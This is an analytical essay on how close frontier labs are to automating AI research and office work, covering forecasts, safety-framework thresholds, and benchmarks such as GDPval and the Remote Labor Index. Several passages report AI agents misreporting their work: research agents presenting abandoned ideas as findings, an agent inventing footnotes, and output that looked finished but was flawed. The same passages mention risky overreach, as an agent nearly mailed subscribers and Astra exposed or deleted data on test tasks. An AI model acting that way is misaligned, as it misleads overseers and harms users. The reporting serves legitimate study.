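Both milestones rest on the assumption that coding separates fairly cleanly from the judgement that surrounds it. The forecasting group FutureSearch, which contributed to *Timelines Forecast*, doubts this. Dan Schwarz explained why in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. He accepts that the definition of a superhuman coder leaves research priorities to people. But once someone has set a priority, such as speeding up a kernel (a small program that does a core calculation on a chip), the agents still have to work out which approach to try first, who should do what and how to put the pieces back together. Human teams need a lot of intelligence and communication to do this, and a benchmark of self-contained tasks hardly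 tests it.

The two sides disagreed in their estimates for *Timelines Forecast*. Each estimated how much progress it would take to get from an AI as good as the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, to a superhuman coder. The figures are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
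| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier labs | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch was more optimistic about long tasks but much more pessimistic about almost everything that makes a real project messier than a benchmark. Schwarz thought the unforeseen difficulties in the last row would most likely involve coordination between agents. The biggest disagreement was over work without tests. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, the researchers training an AI to do it might need about that long just to produce the training data or check the results.

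Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that AI will need little additional time to become able to handle several connected projects, because they think an AI that can do month-long tasks in an enormous codebase will already have most of the necessary skills. That seems plausible for keeping track of the different parts, but less plausible for choosing the approach, since an agent can work for a very long time on a bad one.

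In Greenblatt's experiments, the agents often set poor priorities and tended to stop before attempting serious improvements, much as Schwarz would expect. These habits did little lasting damage on the software projects, because the agents could keep testing and trying again. But they were the main thing holding the agents back on the research task, where progress depended on picking the right idea. Schwarz's objection therefore looks strong except where work is easy to check.

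The objection is also stronger against the superhuman coder than against the automated coder. A superhuman coder has to handle every coding task that the best engineer can, including those that depend on judgement. An automated coder only has to match the output of engineers working without AI, and it could do that by producing enough work to make up for poor coordination. A lab that reached the milestone this way would still want its senior engineers to divide up projects and notice when they are going wrong.

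## Automated AI researcher

At both coding milestones, people still decide what is worth working on. An automated AI researcher would take over at least some of these decisions, but how many depends on the definition. Definitions range from an assistant that carries out tasks people have set to a system that builds its own successor without human involvement.

### From intern to no people at all

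The lower of OpenAI's two milestones is the automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had one. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

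FutureSearch (2026) gave the announcement only a 43% chance of meeting a stricter version of the goal, which requires the system to be autonomous. That doubt seems fair, because OpenAI's records up to July show that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, but a lab with nobody left to define tasks would have little use for an intern, human or AI.

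OpenAI is still working towards the higher milestone, an automated AI researcher. It would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it as something like a whole research lab in a data centre, with people still in charge and setting the goals. He expects that a handful of people could eventually do work that used to take a huge organisation, and calls the resulting concentration of power unprecedented in some ways.

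The phrase "under human supervision" leaves open how many staff OpenAI would still need. It would need hundreds of researchers if an experienced one had to check the reasoning of every group of agents, but Pachocki and a few colleagues could supervise the work themselves if that only meant setting priorities once a month. OpenAI could reasonably announce success in either case. The Decoder summarises a similar scenario that Anthropic has for its own future, in which people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In that scenario, nearly everyone could lose their job even if AI never did research unsupervised.

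*AI 2027* defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, much faster and cheaply enough for the lab to run many copies. This milestone comes after the superhuman coder. Human researchers would then have nothing to add except perhaps the broad aims.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes about "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning an AI that could plausibly build its own successor by itself. This milestone may come before the superhuman AI researcher because it doesn't require the AI to be fast or brilliant. Clark thinks that even a fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself, only more slowly than one with good ideas. A lab could therefore reach his milestone and still lose most of its speed if it dismissed its researchers. In Cotra's terms, Clark's milestone is close to adequacy, whereas a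 superhuman AI researcher would probably take a lab to supremacy.

Clark also expects the first demonstration to involve a model some way behind the frontier, since frontier models cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard. Such a demonstration would give a frontier lab's leaders little reason to think they could manage without their staff.

| Milestone | What people still do | What happens if the technical staff leave |
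|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Define each task, choose priorities, judge the results | Research stops soon after the assigned tasks run out |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Set goals and supervise | Depends on how much supervision it needs and whether the leaders can provide it |
| *AI 2027*'s superhuman AI researcher | At most, set broad aims | Little or no slowdown |
| Clark's R&D with no human involved | Nothing essential | Research continues, possibly much more slowly |

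### What the labs' safety frameworks measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that commits the company to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain capabilities. All three include thresholds for AI R&D. The companies set these thresholds to warn of danger, and only some of the thresholds are about AI replacing people.

| Threshold | What it requires | Replacing staff or speeding up research? |
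|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025 framework) | Help equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Speeding up |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025 framework) | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Either |
| Anthropic, lower threshold before February 2026 | Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Replacing, but only junior staff |
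| Anthropic, higher threshold before February 2026 | A dramatic acceleration of progress | Speeding up |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Fully automating the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerating it | Either |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025 framework) | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Speeding up |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025 framework) | Doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Replacing |

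A lab can cross a threshold for research speed while still employing all its researchers. Conversely, if a lab's AI could maintain the present pace without any staff, its leaders could dismiss everyone, and a framework that measured only speed would not detect the change. DeepMind's automation threshold comes closest to measuring whether leaders still need their staff, because it covers whole teams and takes cost into account.

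According to FutureSearch, DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of its thresholds as not reached.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Cotra thinks it has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace. thezvi notes that the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR then arrived at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so no one can be sure whether the company has reached 2. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

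In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company's overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up R&D before fully automating it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

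For OpenAI, the closest thing to a test of the High threshold is the small poll, worded much like the threshold, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The result suggests that OpenAI's researchers think it has passed High, though a poll of 28 people by their own employer doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI is still far from the Critical threshold, which requires progress at five times the 2024 rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for frontier models since late 2024.

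### Why research taste separates this milestone from coding

A superhuman AI researcher has research taste, which a superhuman coder may lack. Research taste includes choosing which experiments to run and knowing when an approach has hit a dead end.

Research taste can greatly help a lab that can't run every experiment. A lab might have 1,000 ideas for improving its next model, of which 20 would work, and enough compute to test ten a month at full scale. If it chooses at random, it will find a working idea about once every five months. If half the ideas its researchers pick work, it will find five a month, which is 25 times as many. Perfect coders wouldn't close this gap, because they wouldn't give the lab more compute. Real labs narrow it by screening ideas with small experiments first, but somebody still has to judge which of those results to believe.

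Research taste is probably also harder to train than coding. A lab may need months and a very expensive run to learn whether a new training method was a good bet, and it then has feedback on only that one decision.

Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but doubts that it needs to. He thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rest of the time, researchers scale up some aspect of a working system, fix what breaks and scale up again. AI can already do much of this engineering. Many other experiments vary the settings of an earlier one, and researchers automated some of the search for better settings years ago.

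This is a good argument that research could continue without great taste, but a weaker one that leading labs could stay ahead without it. A lab that fixes whatever breaks still has to decide what to scale next and whether a fix has worked, and at the frontier each wrong decision wastes a lot of compute. A rival that kept its best researchers might get the same improvements at a fraction of the cost.

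Anthropic has tested AI's research taste by comparing models with people on choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news's summary, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a rapid improvement in a skill that many people expected to be hard to improve. But the next step in a session already under way is a small decision, and a person had already chosen the research question. The figures also come from Anthropic itself.

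OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at picking promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Infobae reports that some of them complained of "AI slop", poor work they had to review closely before scaling it up. Yet one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in generating ideas for long.

For its November report OpenAI also asked staff who had come up with the core ideas behind two recent models. The answers differed by team:

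- For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea they named. Models had helped to implement them.
- For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own, but that it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.
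- Researchers in post-training (the later stages, which shape how the model behaves) and in safety monitoring said that people had supplied every idea they named for both models.

These answers are recollections, and people tend to remember their own contributions better than anyone else's. Credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is also hard to divide. Because ideas take time to reach a finished model, some of those in GPT-6.2 Astra may date from months earlier, when the agents were weaker. If so, the answers understate what AI contributes today. The researcher whose idea failed until Codex changed it is perhaps the most informative case. He would presumably have counted it as a human idea, but the lab might have needed both him and the AI to get the improvement.

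### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

Taste matters less if the AI can't finish the experiments people choose. OpenAI reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Estimated success rate |
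|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communicating findings | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These tasks are real requests from OpenAI's researchers, which is a big advantage over a benchmark but makes them harder to score. In the company's September report, an AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, the researchers estimated difficulty by how long the task would have taken a person, and the published charts left out sessions with an unclear outcome. The November estimates presumably rely on similar methods, and in both cases OpenAI is evaluating its own products.

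OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and these rates never change. If researchers first delegated only serving tasks and later delegated 40% monitoring and 60% serving tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to about 47%, which is close to the improvement OpenAI reports for the shorter tasks.

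The actual shift was surely smaller, but it may well have been in this direction. OpenAI's September report found that between January and August the use of agents grew especially in technical help and in monitoring runs, two of the things they do best. But researchers were also handing over higher-level work, which would have lowered the success rate. The agents have probably improved a good deal, since the rate rose in both groups of tasks and the models got better over the same months, but it is unknown how much of the doubling is due to that improvement.

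The 35% rate for launching a training run is probably a better guide to how AI would perform without engineers than the 79% rate for monitoring one. An agent can succeed at monitoring by noticing a problem and telling an engineer, which is easier than fixing the run itself.

Technical help may be a better example of AI replacing people. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where colleagues could get help with a broken experiment. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

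Whether a lab could run on agents with success rates like these depends mostly on whether the agents can tell when they have failed. If a project needs ten tasks to succeed, each two to four hours long, agents with a 46% success rate per task have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of completing them all on the first attempt. If the agents recognise every failure and get five independent attempts at each task, the chance rises to about 62%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model fails some tasks every time, and agents often don't recognise failure. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* mentions assignments that looked finished but contained mistakes that took people substantial work to fix.

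### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic calls its ratings on the 0-to-5 scale the R&D Automation Index. It says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, meaning that 26% is rated at level 4, where a person still supervises.

Level 4 is very close to OpenAI's description of an automated AI researcher. If all of Anthropic's work were ever rated level 4 on the index, Anthropic would have roughly what OpenAI is trying to build, but a person would still supervise every task. Only a level 5 rating would be evidence about whether Anthropic could do without those supervisors.

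METR's investigation supports the view that Anthropic's AI is still mostly an assistant. Researchers at the company told METR that progress came mainly from people working with AI, not from AI working fully autonomously. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Its findings are better evidence than the company's own ratings, since METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the labs. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, however, that the labs give METR access and free use of their models. METR's staff also disagreed with one another about some of the findings.

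METR's estimate of the speed-up has another limitation that matters for research taste. It relies on benchmarks of well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, which METR warns may exaggerate the real improvement.

### Giving an agent a whole research question

The most direct way to test whether AI can do research is to give it a research question and evaluate what it produces. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences, but not yet published, so an agent couldn't have seen the findings in training or found them online. Each paper's authors wrote out the research question without hinting at a promising approach, and later graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

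One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike the data it learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for running experiments on rented chips, and unrestricted web access. It could delegate work to other agents and get comments on its drafts from AI reviewers.

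The agents handled the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help from people beyond a fix for one software bug. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Of the eleven who predicted, before seeing any results, whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, nine said they would.

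On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like those the authors had tried first. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. One author, Viet Nguyen, objected that one agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

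The agents had enough time and money. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use, although both could see how much was left and had instructions encouraging them to spend it.

The agents' own AI reviewer assessed their drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections that the human experts later did. A researcher with good taste, told repeatedly that the data were inadequate, would probably have collected better data or started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and that the agents gave them all similar weight. They also point out that two bad papers are not enough to tell whether the reviewer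 recognises quality or just rejects everything.

If AI reviewers are reliable, labs could use their judgements to train better AI researchers, much as they now use tests to train better AI coders. The AI researchers' research taste might then improve quite quickly.

The study is limited because it covers only two papers, and because the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one company's system. But both models predate autumn 2026, and the labs now have stronger ones. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models, and a few acceptances would change the conclusion a lot.

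Earlier systems seem to have done better at producing papers, at least on the surface. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at another leading conference, ICLR. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance. Another company, Intology, reported that the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

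Kirgis and colleagues argue that such acceptances show little, partly because a company can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in (though Sakana did report all three of its submissions). They also argue that reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Workshops are also easier to get into than main conferences. One acceptance in three at a workshop in 2025 is therefore compatible with two rejections by experts in 2026. The second result is more informative because the graders had spent months on the same questions.

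Agents do far better when a computer can score their work. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. A person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. People were still well ahead in a separate test, in which agents had to improve small models through post-training. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April, against 51% for the versions produced by researchers at the companies behind those models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes even faster progress on reproducing published research from the original code and data, with success rates rising from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

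In another experiment that Clark describes, a team of Anthropic's agents beat a human baseline on a problem in AI safety research. A researcher had given the agents a direction, and they could measure their progress with a score. The methods they found haven't yet worked on a full production model. Someone with good research taste might have guessed that in advance, or known what to try next.

The implications for a frontier lab depend on how much of its research resembles the second group of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising a well-defined score. If Clark is right that most of it is the latter, agents that could never get a paper into NeurIPS might still be able to keep a lab's research progressing. They also wouldn't need the originality that a conference requires, because a lab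 can use an old idea that works.

The failures in the shadow evaluations came from a few decisions. An experienced supervisor checking in after five hours could have told the persona agent to return to the methods it had dropped, and one who read the first hostile review could have told it to get better data. Nobody has tested how much a few such interventions would help. If they would rescue most projects, one good researcher could direct dozens of projects. A lab's leaders could then let most of their researchers go, but they would depend more than ever on the remaining few for the judgement that the agents lacked.

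## Drop-in remote worker

The term "drop-in remote worker" comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to progress very quickly. It describes an AI that joins a company as a new remote employee would, learns how the company works, and can then work alone for weeks on a large project. Such an AI could also take over the jobs of a frontier lab's lawyers, accountants and recruiters, which an automated AI researcher would not. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, Aschenbrenner thought that to become drop-in remote workers, chatbots would first need time to reason before answering and the ability to use computers the way people do. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the web but couldn't use Excel.

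"Drop-in" means that the employer doesn't have to rearrange the work for the AI. A new hire on a lab's finance team has to find out who approves what, which suppliers always invoice late, and which written rules people don't follow. They learn most of this by doing the job, without anyone preparing training data for them. To reach this milestone, an AI would also have to learn on the job, and it would need a much wider range of skills than AI research requires.

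A lab could automate its research without reaching this milestone. Much of research has clear feedback, since the lab can measure whether a change to the training method improves the model's scores, though research taste is harder to score. The lab can also rearrange research to suit the AI. It can record every old experiment in a form that agents can search, split projects into pieces that have their own tests, and keep a few people available to answer the agents' questions. That effort is worthwhile for the company's most valuable work, but hardly for an occasional trademark dispute, which also involves courts that the lab can't rearrange.

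In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September announcement for business customers, OpenAI says the model can work in a firm's existing applications "from day one", without custom software to connect it. That would remove one obstacle to a drop-in remote worker. The announcement gives no evidence that the model gets better at a particular job over months, which is probably harder to achieve.

### Two tests of real work with very different scores

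In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. One task was to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another was to write a report on an insurance claim. Experts compared the AI's work with a professional's and picked the better one or called it a tie.

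The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from whole projects that freelancers had already sold to clients on Upwork. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

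| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 240, taken from real commissions |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs and web apps |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |
| Highest published score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

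The gap is clearest in the GPT-5.5 row. The model won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals' work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, but failed about fifteen in sixteen projects on the other test. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the GDPval score suggests that experts usually like the model's work at least as much as a colleague's.

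The gap doesn't seem to be due to the length of the projects. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the models succeed about as often on projects that took a person many hours as on quick ones, and if anything slightly more often. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) had given length as one reason for the gap in February, before these results came out.

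The kind of output probably matters much more. AI is better with text than with images, sound and 3D shapes, and freelance projects often require hours of work in specialised design software. Scale AI found that the most common problems in the early agents' failed projects were amateurish quality (45.6%) and incomplete work (35.7%). The agents' successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are much closer to GDPval's tasks. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen.

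The source of the tasks may matter too. GDPval uses tasks written for the test, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses projects that came from paying clients. Both tests supply all the necessary information at the start and allow no questions. Brand and Burnham therefore argue that even top scores would show that AI is a good assistant for isolated tasks, not a drop-in replacement for a whole job. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients.

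A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, is closer to the work of a lab's finance and legal staff. It covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and it hides the relevant files among duplicates and documents from unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30%, although the tasks take people only about two hours. The clutter may partly explain the low score, but the developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

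### Whether the gap has closed

The gap remains large, though AI has improved quickly on the freelance projects. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in autumn 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Part of the rise came from a better setup. The first agents had an hour and $30 per project, while the July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the other models had $50. Better models probably account for most of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after the developers had made large improvements to the original setup.

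An AI that completes only 15.8% of projects acceptably is hard to use. If every attempt cost the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950, while clients had paid freelancers an average of $633. Someone would also have to identify the acceptable projects. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for this, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A manager who relied on that judge would have accepted mostly bad work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a lab could use it to choose a model but not to decide whether to trust that model's work.

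Scale AI's leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, both newer than Fable 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch tables include neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index. Other results in those tables suggest that the gap has narrowed. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, against 67.5% for Fable 5. BenchCAD tests computer-aided design, which is one of the main kinds of work in the Remote Labor Index. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from its predecessor's 18.1%.

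### Epoch tries to hand over its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a real job. A researcher at Epoch AI took three tasks that its staff had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI to do it, and judged whether he would use the result.

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's and some features were missing. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.
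- **Writing an article from supplied survey data.** Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs and some of the questions, and made claims it had no evidence for. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he still preferred to start again from scratch. His chances were 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the end of 2028.
- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** This takes him about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas managed that but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. He gave this 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

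The models did worst on the routine publishing task, which counts against the expectation that AI will take over simple office work first. But this is one person's judgement of models that are now old, after little effort to get the best out of them. The main problem in the publishing task was using a computer, and AI has since become much better at that. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task.

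He didn't conclude that he would lose his job once AI could do all three tasks. If AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such leftover work only after AI has taken over the rest, so a list of today's tasks tends to make a job look easier to automate than it is.

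### Which could come first

If a drop-in remote worker has to be able to do any remote job, it can't arrive before an automated AI researcher, because AI research is a remote job. Which comes first is an open question only if the term means an AI that can do most ordinary office jobs.

AI research might be automated before other remote work because labs care about it most, understand it best and can reorganise it around their agents. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sketches a timeline in which AI fully automates AI R&D one month before it can do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Other fields then catch up because the automated researchers find ways for AI to learn a job from less data, and help to collect the data. Redwood wrote the timeline to show what Anthropic's prediction would require and thought it very unlikely, so its dates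 are not a forecast. A one-month gap also seems too short to me, because an AI can't learn how a company handles a year-long lawsuit in a few weeks unless someone kept very good records of earlier ones.

Most office jobs require far less originality than top research, and businesses will pay a great deal for AI that can do them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves steadily across many kinds of task at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, AI could become good enough for routine legal and financial work while the hardest research decisions still need people. However, the study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, and an AI that can do separate tasks may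 still be unable to learn a job.

Inside a frontier lab, AI seems more likely to automate research before other office work than after it, mainly because the lab can change how it does research but has little control over how the rest of the world does business. If AI could do the office work first, the lab's leaders would still depend on their researchers almost as much, since automating marketing, for example, wouldn't remove the need for people to build the next model.

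### The people outside research

Automating research would also remove some of the work that supports it, such as recruiting researchers and coordinating engineers. The remaining jobs would mostly involve dealing with people outside the lab, such as negotiating for chips and electricity, selling the models, raising money, and handling courts and regulators. A lab that neglected this work would eventually run out of money for compute, however good its automated researchers were.

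So leaders would still need people in these jobs, but rarely the particular people who hold them. There are far more good corporate lawyers than people who can rescue a frontier training run, and a lab can hire an outside law firm. If the whole legal department resigned over a plan, the lab could keep developing its next model while its leaders looked for replacements. The department could still cause trouble by telling the board or the press what it knew.

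AI is already taking over parts of this work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) mentions growing use of AI by the company's sales, marketing, finance and user operations teams. OpenAI's marketing and developer teams have used Astra to turn three hours of multi-camera footage into a promotional video. Leaders may therefore need far fewer of these employees well before an AI can do any of their jobs from start to finish.

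Security staff are the main exception, and a leader who had replaced every researcher might still need their cooperation. They know how the lab protects its models and who has access to what, and a leader can't safely give that knowledge to a stranger at short notice. Even rare mistakes in their work can also do serious damage. OpenAI tested Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful errors, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data, and it caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of them, down from 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate on ordinary work should be much lower, but an agent with access to a lab's most valuable secrets might take thousands of actions a day.

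## Tasks that may keep people necessary after a milestone is passed

Security staff are one example of people a lab might still need once AI does most of its work. As AI takes over more of a job, the pace of the whole job depends increasingly on the parts AI does badly. OpenAI expects this in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

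Computer scientists have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the time the job now takes as a fraction of the time it used to take. If p is 90%, the job can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does its share instantly.

### Speeding people up and replacing them

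Amdahl's law covers a lab where AI speeds up part of the work and people do the rest at their old speed. A leader who wants to dismiss those people also has to know how fast AI would do their work. In the invented example below, a round of research took 100 days before AI. AI now does 90% of the work 30 times faster, but it would do the other 10% at one fifth of human speed.

| Who does the work | Days on the 90% | Days on the last tenth | Total days | Speed compared with before AI |
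|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before AI | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| AI and people | 3 | 10 | 13 | 7.7 |
| AI alone | 3 | 50 | 53 | 1.9 |
| AI alone, if it can't do the last tenth | 3 | Never finishes | Never finishes | 0 |

Without its staff, this lab is still almost twice as fast as it was before AI, but 75% slower than a rival that has the same AI and kept its staff.

To pass the 25% test, the AI would have to do the last tenth at about 70% of human speed. Speeding up the other 90% wouldn't help. If AI did that part at 60 times human speed instead of 30, the round would take 11.5 days with staff and 51.5 without, so losing the staff would slow the lab by 78%. Better coding agents can therefore make a lab more dependent on the people who do what the agents can't.

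If the AI is slow at some of the work, a lab might make up for it by running more copies. Extra copies are much less useful if the AI doesn't know how to do the work. The example also has the two parts of the work happening one after the other, whereas in a real lab many projects overlap and a slow task delays only the projects waiting for it.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research fivefold at the superhuman coder milestone, 25-fold at the superhuman AI researcher milestone, and 250-fold and 2,000-fold at later milestones. Some readers objected that this forecast conflicted with Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and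 no better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times as fast. These readers also suspected that the term "AI research" was too narrow to cover everything that goes into a better model, such as collecting data and testing for safety.

Lifland's side replies that an AI's weakest skill determines whether it has reached a milestone. A superhuman AI researcher has to be able to do any part of the job that would otherwise hold up the rest. Lifland himself allows that the AI may be worse than people at a few activities, as long as it isn't much worse. Speed matters too, because if the AI is only as good as people at the last ten activities but does them 30 times as fast, the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000.

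The reply works as a point about definitions, but it turns the disagreement into one about dates, because AI could be excellent at most of the job long before it can do the rest. The forecasters estimated that people working without AI's help would need 1.5 to 10 years to go from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who takes the objection seriously should expect that step to take longer.

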